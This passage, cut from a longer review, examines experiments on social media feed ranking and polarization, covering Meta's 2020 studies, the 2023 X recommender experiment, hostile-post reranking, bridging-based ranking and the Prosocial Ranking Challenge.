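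Their example comes from the project's study of account deactivation, where a shift in votes would have counted as significant without the correction. The complaint applies much less to polarization in the three feed experiments, because those estimates were already close to zero. A strict standard can keep a barely detectable effect from counting as significant, but it doesn't make the estimate smaller. Meta's influence over which questions the researchers asked is harder to dismiss, and it applies to the exposure results as much as the attitude results.

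### The emergency changes to ranking

Meta changed Facebook's usual ranking during the experiment. It introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election, some meant to limit false claims of voter fraud by showing less news from untrustworthy outlets. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, but they acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

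In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used another Meta dataset to estimate the effect of the emergency measures. From election day until early March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than before. They conclude that the measures may explain much of the difference Guess and colleagues found between the two feeds, and that readers should not assume Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation to the same extent.

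By a rough calculation, the chronological feed would have raised the share of untrustworthy content by 28% to 46% compared with ordinary ranking, instead of 68.8%. If the share under ordinary ranking is 100, it falls to 76 under the emergency measures. If the measures applied from election day, they covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and the ranked feed averaged about 87. The chronological feed had 68.8% more than that, or about 146. If the measures applied throughout, the ranked feed averaged 76 and the chronological feed about 128.

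So the objection makes the finding smaller but does not reverse it. The calculation is approximate because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by accounts with two or more reports against them. The calculation also assumes that the measures had no effect on the chronological feed and caused the whole 24% drop. The start date is uncertain too. Iyer describes another paper from the project in which views of widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, at about the time Meta was introducing the measures.

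This dispute is mainly about exposure, but if ordinary ranking is more polarizing than the emergency version, the attitude results would understate its harm. However, participants had already spent several weeks with their assigned feeds before election day, and the project's next survey began the day after. If ordinary ranking had strong effects within a few weeks, that survey should have picked up some sign of them. Bagchi and colleagues also make a broader complaint that researchers have to register their plans in advance, while platforms can change the system under study without telling anyone. That complaint is hard to answer, and the public still doesn't know the timing or effect of most of the 63 measures.

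### Three months after years of use

The experiment tested what happens when existing users leave a ranked feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that nobody should expect polarization that built up over years to reverse within weeks. Nyhan and colleagues accept that their design can't measure effects from before the experiment, but they found no sign that people who had joined Facebook more recently responded differently. This is some evidence against the objection, but it can't replace an experiment on people who are new to social media.

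This objection applies only to the attitude results. A feed changes as soon as the platform changes the ranking, so three months was plenty of time to measure exposure. The concern that removing something may have a weaker effect than adding it also applies only to the attitude results. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content but, for ethical reasons, did not try increasing it, and they note that an increase might polarize people more than a reduction depolarizes them.

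Cunningham says that Facebook had already sharply reduced the amount of partisan content in circulation by the time of the experiments. If so, the ranked feed of 2020 may have been milder than the one people complained about in 2016, and switching it off would have made less difference. Malhotra says that the results apply only to the algorithms as they were in the autumn of 2020.

The results may be even less informative about feeds today. In *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful*, the political scientist Kevin Munger pointed out that the papers appeared 32 months after the experiments, and that TikTok had changed how platforms distribute posts by then. Facebook has since added more posts from strangers, so turning its ranking off today could have a larger effect on both what users see and their attitudes.

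Munger also objects that the experiments measured effects on readers, when the larger effects may be on the people who write the posts. Milli and colleagues raise the same limitation.

All the participants were in the United States during a bitter election campaign, when most people had already made up their minds and were hearing about politics everywhere, which makes persuasion difficult. In a calmer period, or in a country with more parties and less settled loyalties, the same change to the feed might shift opinions more, and the feed might contain a different mix of posts. Nyhan and colleagues call for replications abroad. Munger (2025), in *What Did We Learn About Political Communication from the Meta2020 Partnership?*, sees a tension between how precise the project's estimates are and how widely they apply.

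## The 2023 feed experiment on X

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues moved some X users from the chronological feed to the recommender feed and others in the opposite direction. The Meta experiment had only moved people off ranked feeds. Users moved to X's recommender feed ended up with more conservative opinions on several current issues than similar users who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the recommender off had no comparable effect.

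### Recruitment and assignment

X already let users choose between the two feeds, so the researchers didn't need the company's cooperation. The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Of the 6,043 who finished the opening survey, 4,965 also finished the closing one about seven weeks later. Participants earned $2.50 for using their assigned feed and returning for the closing survey. A Swiss public research grant funded the payments. About 46% of participants were Democrats, 21% Republicans and 32% independents.

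At the start, 76% of participants used the recommender feed and 24% used the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, so about half of each group had to switch. They then compared the people who switched with those who had started on the same feed and stayed on it. Most people kept to their assigned feed (85% by their own account, 89% in the browser data).

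Some participants also installed an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds (784 people at the start and 599 at the end). The researchers collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 people followed.

### Opinions moved in one direction only

These are the results at the end of the seven weeks, with the number of people in each group:

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological (626) | Switched to recommender (580) | Stayed on recommender (1,918) | Switched to chronological (1,841) |
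|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching the recommender on raised the priority given to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 percentage points. It also raised the share who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points and lowered the share with a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky by 7.4 points. None of the differences among people who started on the recommender feed was statistically significant.

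The researchers asked about policies and current events only in the closing survey, so the effects are differences between randomly assigned groups rather than measured changes in each person's opinion. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but chance differences matter more in small groups. The 5.5-point effect on the Trump question amounts to about 32 people out of 580.

To reduce the risk of picking out a chance result, the researchers combined all the questions on policies and current events into one index. Switching the recommender on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, that shift would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, called the effects small by the usual conventions in an interview for *X’s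 feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026), but pointed out that they appeared within seven weeks and that people use these feeds for years.

In *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, Costa similarly asks what a few years on the feed could do if seven weeks can shift opinions. The table suggests that they may not do much more. After seven weeks, people who switched to the recommender feed held roughly the same opinions as people who had used it all along. If the effect kept growing for years, the long-term users should have been well to the right of those who had just switched. However, the people who start on each feed differ in other ways, so the match could be a coincidence.

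### No effect on party loyalty or hostility

Switching the recommender on or off did not detectably affect partisanship or affective polarization. The estimated effects on a measure combining the two were −0.004 and 0.002 standard deviations. The estimates are precise enough to rule out effects larger than about 0.04, partly because the researchers could adjust for answers to the same questions in the opening survey. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that political identities may take longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

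Issue polarization may still have risen. When Gauthier and colleagues split the sample by party, the effects came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. A rightward shift on only one side widens the gap between them. The researchers warn that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. If Republicans and independents were spread evenly across the sample, only about 650 of them would have started on the chronological feed.

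In T-invariant's *Social Networks*, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, another of the researchers, explained the difference between the parties by saying that persuasion works mostly on people who are in doubt. This fits independents well but the Trump result less well, because the paper found signs that the effect on that question was concentrated among his more loyal supporters. The posts may have shifted their views by giving them more arguments for something they already half believed.

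### Less news, more activists

The researchers used the language model Llama 3 to label more than 268,000 posts from each kind of feed. The differences in the last column are adjusted for who the user was and when the posts were collected, so they don't exactly equal the gaps between the first two columns.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Recommender feed | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
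| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +2.9 points |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +1.0 point |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | −15.5 points |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +5.9 points |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +9.1 points |

The largest change was in posts from news organisations, which fell by more than half. Entertainment replaced more of these posts than activist content did. The recommender cut posts from liberal and conservative news outlets by the same proportion, about 56%, but participants' chronological feeds had contained more than twice as many from liberal outlets, so the cut removed more liberal posts than conservative ones. Some of the feed's rightward shift could therefore come from a rule that reduces news, even if the recommender has no rule about politics.

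The recommender also chose posts that were far more popular, with a median of 933 likes compared with 40 in the chronological feed. Ranking by engagement could easily demote news if people read news posts without liking them.

Zhuravskaya told T-invariant that the experiment can't separate the effect of losing news from the effect of gaining conservative posts, because the two changes happened together. Researchers would need to control a ranking system themselves and make one change at a time.

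### A tilt to the right is not a filter bubble

A filter bubble would show Democrats fewer conservative posts and Republicans more. X's recommender feed showed both groups more:

| Users | Conservative share of political posts, chronological feed | Same share, recommender feed |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Republicans and independents | 52.4% | 54.2% |

Democrats saw more cross-cutting content with the recommender on than in their chronological feeds, which were drawn from accounts they had chosen to follow. Liberal posts still made up over 90% of the political content they saw with the recommender on. An auditor who checked only for narrowing would count this as an improvement for Democrats and would find slight narrowing for Republicans, whose feeds already contained plenty of conservative posts. These results fit Petrova's report that X's recommendations clash more with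 the values of left-leaning users.

The pattern for political activists looks more like a bubble. For both groups of users, the recommender increased posts from activists on the user's own side more than posts from activists on the other side. X's feed could therefore lean right overall and still show each side more posts from its own activists.

Narrowing would be expected to move Democrats left and Republicans right, while a tilt would be expected to move everyone the same way if all were equally open to persuasion. The experiment found movement to the right among non-Democrats and almost none among Democrats, which suggests a tilt acting on people who differ in how readily they accept the message.

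### How followed accounts could make the effect last

Gauthier and colleagues propose the following sequence:

1. The recommender shows a user posts by conservative activists whom the user does not follow.
2. The user likes some of the posts and follows the activists.
3. The activists' posts now appear in the user's chronological feed too.
4. If the user later switches the recommender off, the posts keep coming, and so does their influence.

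Zhuravskaya calls this a "ratchet effect". A few new accounts can change a chronological feed a great deal, because the accounts that post most often take up the most space. Suppose someone follows 20 accounts that each post five times a day, and two of them are conservative. Conservative posts make up 10% of the 100 daily posts in the feed. If the person then follows three conservative activists who each post 20 times a day, that share rises to 44%, or 70 of 160 posts.

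The data support the first three steps. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the recommender followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Switching did not make people more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. The extension recorded both feeds for each user, including what the switchers' chronological feeds would have contained. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in those feeds than in the chronological feeds of people who stayed.

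That figure is surprisingly large. If 3.7% more people followed a conservative account, and their feeds went from no conservative posts to nothing else, the average would rise by only 3.7 points. The rest would have to come from people who already followed conservative accounts and followed more, from differences in how the researchers classified accounts, or from chance. Chance is a real possibility because the confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points and relatively few people ran the extension.

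The evidence for the last step comes from a different group, people who had long used the recommender and then switched it off. They followed conservative accounts about as often as those who kept it on (10.0% and 9.8%). Their feeds showed more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets and fewer from liberal activists, but the share of conservative posts stayed about the same, as the mechanism predicts.

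Nobody in the experiment switched the recommender on, switched it off again and then answered a survey, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, told journalists that they do persist, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Zhuravskaya is more careful and says that the team can't tell how long the effect lasts.

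The experiment also randomised people's feeds, not the accounts they followed, so it can't show that following the activists kept opinions in place. People may have kept an opinion once they had formed it, or they may have changed their minds first and then looked for accounts that agreed with them. To test persistence directly, researchers could switch the recommender on for a group of chronological users, then switch it off for a random half of them and survey everyone some months later. To test the role of followed accounts, they could remove the newly followed accounts from some people's feeds.

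If the mechanism is right, it helps explain why the Meta experiment found no effect on attitudes, since participants who moved to a chronological feed kept the friends, pages and groups they already had. It might also explain why quitting a platform seems to do more than changing its feed, because deactivating an account removes the posts of followed accounts as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized.

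### Is the asymmetry real?

A significant effect in one group and no significant effect in another do not prove that the two effects differ. The group that started on the chronological feed had only 1,206 people, so its estimates are uncertain. The relevant tests, which Gauthier and colleagues report in their supplementary material, check whether switching the algorithmic feed off undid the effects of switching it on.

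A rough check of the published estimates suggests that switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off did not have equal and opposite effects, which would add up to about zero. On the combined index, the estimated effect was 0.124 standard deviations for switching on and 0.017 for switching off, both in the conservative direction. Their sum, 0.141, has a standard error of roughly 0.05, which puts it nearly three standard errors from zero, a gap that would seldom arise by chance. Switching off could have moved opinions back to the left by at most about 0.03 standard deviations, a quarter of the effect of switching on.

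The public plan for the experiment gives more reason for caution. Hodler (2023), in *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, registered it as a comparison between people assigned to the recommender feed and people assigned to the chronological one. The public entry names opinions on Ukraine as an outcome but does not mention splitting people by the feed they started on. (Some fields are hidden, and the split may be in them.) Without the split, the effect almost disappears:

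0.24 × 0.124 − 0.76 × 0.017 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

The first term is the effect among the 24% who started on the chronological feed. The second is subtracted because, among the other 76%, people assigned to the recommender scored very slightly lower on the index. The total of 0.02 is too small for this experiment to distinguish from zero.

Splitting the results by starting feed is still sensible, because switching a recommender on and switching it off are different changes, and the researchers recorded each person's feed before assigning a new one. But Widmer told Dolan that the team had not expected the effects to be so clearly one-directional. The asymmetry was found in one experiment, and it needs a replication in which researchers predict it in advance.

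### People who had chosen the chronological feed

Even if the asymmetry is real, the direction of the switch may not have caused it. Because the recommender feed was X's default, everyone who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older than the other participants and more likely to be white (82% against 77%) and to have a degree (63% against 56%). They also used X more often, and more of them used it for serious news.

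Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each starting group to resemble the other on these characteristics, and the results held. They acknowledge that they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. Someone who reads every post carefully might both prefer a chronological feed and respond more strongly to new posts. Such a person might also have changed their mind if the recommender had been switched off, but the experiment could not test this because people who started on the chronological feed were not using the recommender.

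Many people who had chosen the chronological feed had probably used the ranked feed before, since Twitter introduced ranking in 2016. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist in Madrid, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the experiment gives no information about people who are new to the platform. If one period of exposure has a permanent effect, former users of the ranked feed should already have experienced it, and switching the feed on again should have had less effect.

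People who had to switch feeds dropped out slightly more often than those who did not (22.7% compared with 20.9%). The researchers recalculated the effects under extreme assumptions about who had left and concluded that the dropouts did not explain the results.

### Owner or audience

The experiment can't show whether Elon Musk tilted X to the right, though many readers took it as evidence that he had. Zhuravskaya told T-invariant that the data are consistent with both a deliberate decision by the owner and a neutral system that promotes whatever holds people's attention. She sees some indirect evidence for the neutral explanation. The recommender added slightly more posts by liberal activists than by conservative ones, yet people did not follow the liberal activists in greater numbers. The ranking had also favoured the right in most of the countries studied in 2020, before Musk bought the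 company.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, also favours this explanation in the reactions collected by Science Media Centre Spain. He argues that a feed optimised for attention will amplify whichever political side attracts the most engagement, so the same system could favour the left elsewhere. Zhuravskaya responds to the broader claim that a platform only reflects its users by pointing out that the recommender sharply cut news, which she attributes to the ranking's design. Both can be right, since a company can choose a ranking goal without any political motive and still be responsible for its political effects.

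Timothy Graham, a media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the tilt may have grown since the experiment. He and Mark Andrejevic analysed prominent political accounts during the 2024 election campaign. Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, the day of an assassination attempt on Trump. Views of Musk's posts then rose by 138% and reposts by 238%, far more than for other accounts. The assassination attempt would have drawn attention to Musk's posts under any ranking, but they also found that right-leaning accounts kept a greater advantage in visibility for the rest of the period studied.

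### How far the result applies

The outside experts mostly praised the method but disagreed about how much the effect matters. In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, Judith Möller, a communication researcher in Hamburg, called the experiment very careful. She thinks it confirms that media content affects how people judge particular issues, but does not show that media can fundamentally change political attitudes. The null result on partisanship supports her reading.

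Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, puts more weight on the number of people affected. About 21% of American adults, or over 50 million people, say they use X, and journalists and politicians spread its arguments to people who don't use it. A small average shift could matter at that scale. However, multiplying the experiment's effect by 50 million would overstate the total, because the effect appeared only when people switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. It also seems to be concentrated among non-Democrats, and Gauthier and colleagues expect it to be smaller among people who seldom use X.

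The direction of the effect may also be specific to the United States in 2023. Möller told the Science Media Center that researchers would first have to check whether X favours conservative content in Germany at all, and that only 5% of the population there uses X for news, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's Opinion Machine*. Widmer also warns against assuming that every platform's algorithm has the same effect.

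X has since replaced the system that the experiment tested, and the code it later released does not show whether the new one still leans right. According to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, an AI model now fills most of the "For You" feed, and the data behind the model are unclear. Outsiders would have to collect posts from real feeds again to find out whether the new system leans right.

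## Changing what the ranking rewards

The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X compared ranked feeds with chronological ones. Some researchers think this leaves out the most useful option, a feed that still ranks posts but rewards something other than engagement. They agree with critics that engagement-based ranking can do harm, but they blame the goal of engagement rather than ranking itself. They argue that a platform that switches ranking off also loses its best means of pushing harmful posts down. Facebook's 2020 chronological feed, for example, contained less uncivil content but a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources. A platform could try to rank posts in a way that reduces both.

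According to Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025), some researchers consider chronological ordering too imprecise because it moves thousands of harmless posts along with the harmful ones, which dilutes any effect on attitudes. They would rather find the posts that make people hostile and move only those.

### Moving hostile posts down or up

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested this on X without the company's help. In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans, who installed a browser extension that rearranged their "For You" feeds. They used a language model to count how many of eight attitudes each political post expressed, including support for partisan violence, opposition to cooperation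 between the parties, and distrust of other people. They treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. About 11% of the posts in participants' feeds met that standard.

The study lasted ten days. The extension left the feeds unchanged for the first three, then moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds. In a parallel experiment with other participants, it added hostile posts chosen to match each person's politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

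| Compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down (727 people) | Hostile posts added (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the study | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, while reading | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |
| Anger, while reading | −5.05 points | +5.13 points |

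(All the feelings are on scales from 0 to 100. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.)

Both intervals for the final survey come close to zero, so neither result would be very convincing alone, but they are more convincing together because the two changes had opposite effects. The effects were oddly similar in size, since one change removed roughly ten hostile posts from every hundred and the other added two or three. Hostile posts from a reader's own side may have an especially strong effect, or the similarity may be chance.

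Piccardi and colleagues carried out the final survey the day after the study ended, so nobody knows how long the warmer feelings lasted. By then, the changes in anger and sadness had stopped showing up. The researchers point out that a platform would apply the new ranking continuously, so the effect would not need to last after the ranking stopped. That is reasonable, but seven days of treatment can't show whether the effect would grow over a year or fade as readers got used to the new feed. They compare the size of the shift to about three years of rising polarization in the United States, but that comparison doesn't indicate how long the shift would last.

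The study also included only people who identified with a party, used X on a computer, and had feeds with at least 5% political content. The last requirement ruled out about a quarter of the people screened. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello praises the method but says the effect on voting is unknown.

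Gayo Avello thinks the result challenges the 2020 Meta experiment, which found no effect on polarization. Walter Quattrociocchi thinks the two results are consistent, because changing the political balance of a feed often does little while reducing animosity has a measurable effect. The amounts of hostile content removed support this view. Facebook's chronological feed removed one or two uncivil posts in every hundred, while the extension on X removed about ten hostile ones. The two teams defined hostility differently, so the comparison is rough.

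### Adding news from the other side

A platform could also reward political variety. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to either liberal or conservative news outlets. The offers changed the slant of the news sites people visited. People who received news from the other side became less negative about the opposing party, by about one degree on the feeling thermometer, but Levy found no evidence that their political opinions changed. By contrast, the 2023 experiment on X found a shift in opinions but none in feelings towards the parties.

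Levy also found that Facebook was less likely to show people posts from outlets they disagreed with than from outlets they agreed with, even when they had subscribed to both. This is close to a filter bubble in the strict sense, because people had accepted the subscriptions and the ranking then reduced how much they saw from the opposing outlets. A platform could correct this by giving subscribed outlets equal prominence, though a gain of one degree suggests the benefits would be modest.

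Experiments with video give less reason to expect that adjusting political slant will change attitudes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used an imitation of YouTube to vary how partisan recommendations were. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, more partisan recommendations influenced what people watched but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. Participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania, so the experiments could detect quick persuasion but not the slow kind that critics fear. The researchers also varied the slant of the videos rather than their hostility, so the result doesn't conflict with the one from X.

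### How bridging-based ranking works

Bridging-based ranking rewards posts that people on opposing sides both value. It doesn't require anyone to label posts as hostile, and it doesn't simply alternate left and right. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes the most common version as "diverse approval", in which a post's rank depends on the share of each group that approves of it. One simple way to combine the shares is to take the lowest:

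bridging score = the smaller of (approval on the left, approval on the right)

Suppose 50 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning users see two posts, and 40 of them like each one.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Likes from the left | 36 of 50 (72%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Likes from the right | 4 of 50 (8%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Total likes | 40 | 40 |
| Predicted engagement for a left-leaning user | 72% | 40% |
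| Predicted engagement for a right-leaning user | 8% | 40% |
| Bridging score | 8% | 40% |

A system that counted total likes would rank the posts equally. A personalised engagement system would put A first for people on the left and B first for people on the right, while a bridging system would put B first for everyone. *Bridging Systems* (2023) uses a similar illustration and warns that it oversimplifies both kinds of ranking. A real platform would probably combine a bridging score with predictions of what interests each user, because a bridging score alone would give everyone the same feed.

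The choice of formula also affects which posts rank higher. For example, 60% of the left and 20% of the right might like post A, while 30% of each side like post B. Ranking by the smaller share puts B higher (30% against 20%), while ranking by the product of the two shares puts A higher (12% against 9%). Measurement alone cannot settle how much enthusiasm on one side should make up for indifference on the other.

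The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes, a feature on X that lets users attach explanatory notes to misleading posts. X shows a note publicly only if people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an early version of the feature, explains that the system does not sort raters into two camps. It learns a position for each rater and each note from the pattern of ratings, and estimates how much of a note's support those positions explain. In simplified form:

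predicted rating = note's general helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

Suppose 90 raters are on the left (position +1) and 10 are on the right (−1). If 80% of the left and none of the right find a note helpful, its raw average is 72%. The equation instead gives it a general helpfulness of 40% and a position of 40%, because 40 + 40 = 80 and 40 − 40 = 0. A note that 60% of each side find helpful has a general helpfulness of 60%. The second note wins, although the first has a higher average, so one side can't push a note through simply by turning up in greater numbers. (The real system makes further corrections, such as allowing for raters who are generous to every note.)

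*Birdwatch* presents evidence that notes selected this way can inform readers and reduce the spread of misinformation. YouTube also uses a bridging-based algorithm to select notes on videos, according to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), and Meta has used diverse approval as a signal for ranking comments. Because these systems choose notes and comments rather than feed posts, their success is only indirect evidence about feeds.

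Platforms can also estimate bridging from a post's wording, without knowing who liked it. Jigsaw, a Google unit, built classifiers that score text for qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) reports that readers perceived discussions under news articles as more respectful, trustworthy and interesting when researchers reordered the comments using scores of this kind. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues in which a bridging feed brought liberals and conservatives closer to consensus in some cases. A different algorithm, designed to draw on collective intelligence, made their factual judgements more accurate.

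### Five redesigned feeds over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested several of these ideas on real platforms. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues held a competition for alternative ranking systems, chose three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension then changed the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American volunteers between September 2024 and February 2025. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including 2,729 in a control group that kept the usual ranking.

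| Feed | What the extension did | Change in affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and curiosity | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Lower, not significant |
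| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Across all five feeds, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, equal to roughly two and a half years of its growth in the United States. Part of this came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 2.11-degree change on X, which covers only warmth towards the other party.

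The result is consistent with the Meta experiment. According to Cunningham, that experiment could rule out only effects larger than 0.03 standard deviations, and the average effect here is slightly smaller. Both studies could be right even if a chronological feed and a redesigned one had similar effects.

There are also reasons for caution about the new estimate. The researchers measured ten primary outcomes, and the effect on polarization only just met the usual standard for statistical significance. They found no change in empathy, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds had extra news, though general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although dropout was similar across the groups. However, the extension worked only on computers, so people who also scrolled on their phones still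 saw the ordinary feed there, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

The experiment also had no chronological group, so it can't show that redesigned ranking does better than no ranking. A newer study, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), included one. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues ran three feeds on Bluesky, a smaller platform that lets outsiders build their own feeds, over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one limited the influence of the prolific, extreme accounts that tend to dominate political discussion.

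Northwestern University reports that the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. It also made people worse at judging what others considered normal. The other two feeds both gave users a positive experience. These findings support the criticism of engagement-based ranking, but they weaken the claim that switching ranking off gives up a valuable tool, since the chronological feed also avoided the problem.

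*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* and the X experiment are still unusual in finding any effect on polarization. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommender systems, finds clearer evidence that redesigns have changed what people see than that they have reduced polarization.

### Who decides what counts as hostile

Someone has to decide which posts a redesigned feed pushes down. Piccardi and colleagues took their eight categories of attitude from earlier research on threats to democracy, and their language model mostly agreed with human judges about which posts fitted. But people can agree that a post opposes cooperation between the parties and still disagree about whether that makes it harmful. Dissidents often distrust officials and reject compromise, sometimes with good reason. Requiring four of the eight attitudes protects a post that expresses only one or two, but a furious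 post about a real abuse of power could still be pushed down.

The screening rules for *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* raise similar problems. For the Challenging Stereotypes feed, a language model rejected candidate posts that were strongly partisan, too pessimistic or conspiratorial, and its instructions counted a post as conspiratorial if it reflected "a lack of social trust". An accurate report of corruption might be rejected for that reason. The rule applied only to posts the researchers were considering adding, but the ones they added replaced political posts already in people's feeds.

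Classifiers can also measure the wrong thing. The researchers dropped a score for nuance because it mostly measured comment length, and they dropped one for profanity because it flagged too many constructive posts. They did not systematically validate the language model that predicted what Republicans and Democrats would both value.

Chenyan Jia, who worked on the X experiment, told Northeastern University that the team avoided deleting posts because of concerns about censorship: "We didn't remove anything". Anyone who scrolled far enough could still find the demoted posts, but participants saw 91% fewer of them, so for most readers the difference between demotion and removal was small.

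A better reply is that every ranked feed demotes something. X's recommender cut posts from news organisations by more than half, and users had no say in that either. Stray and colleagues add that they want to make conflict more constructive, not eliminate it. Neither reply settles who should choose the rules, but both make it hard to treat engagement-based ranking as neutral.

Bridging based on people's votes avoids some of these judgements. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that it can work at scale without overt discretion by a platform or government. But bridging can bury minority concerns. Suppose ten of the 100 users in the earlier example belong to a religious minority, five on each side of politics. All ten like a post about discrimination against them, and nobody else does. Its bridging score is 10%, so a mildly amusing video that 30% of each side like will outrank it. An engagement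 system would at least show the post to the ten people who care about it.

Counting the minority as a third group doesn't fix this, because the lowest of the three shares is still 10%. It would help protect the minority from attacks, though. If 60% of each side liked a post attacking the minority and none of the minority did, the score would fall from 60% to zero. But the minority would still have no way to bring its own complaints to wider attention. A platform could reserve part of the feed for posts that matter intensely to a small group, but it would again have to decide which groups qualify.

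### Whether platforms would accept lower engagement

A company that earns money from attention may refuse changes that reduce the time people spend on its platform. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, people with redesigned feeds spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms don't always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business, because X's existing ranking apparently wasn't maximising time. However, one of the redesigned feeds, Diverse Approval, which was the closest to bridging by votes, reduced time on X.

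Although users spent more time on the feeds, their reports of positive experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations overall, mainly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes feeds. Both added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, and the researchers suspect that some users missed the content they had lost or disliked having their assumptions challenged. The feed that combined bridging with less toxic content is the most promising of the five because it reduced polarization without a significant decline in users' experiences.

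Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on engagement, but their experiment could have missed a loss that matters to an advertising business. When the extension moved hostile posts down, the like rate was 4.15%, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and the repost rate was 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. When the extension added hostile posts, both rates were higher than in the control group.

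Brady told MediaCat's *Study* that the trade-off between engagement and less divisive content "may be overstated", because users of the redesigned Bluesky feed did not get bored and leave. X has since made a similar change. 404 Media (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that the company knew its prediction of replies was the biggest source of ragebait. X therefore gave predicted replies to friends' posts fifteen times more weight, and Bier said this reduced ragebait by "[an] order of magnitude". That would be a cut of about 90%, close to the browser extension's reduction in hostile posts on X, but Bier gave no data that would let outsiders check his claim.

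## Effects on a whole platform versus effects on one user

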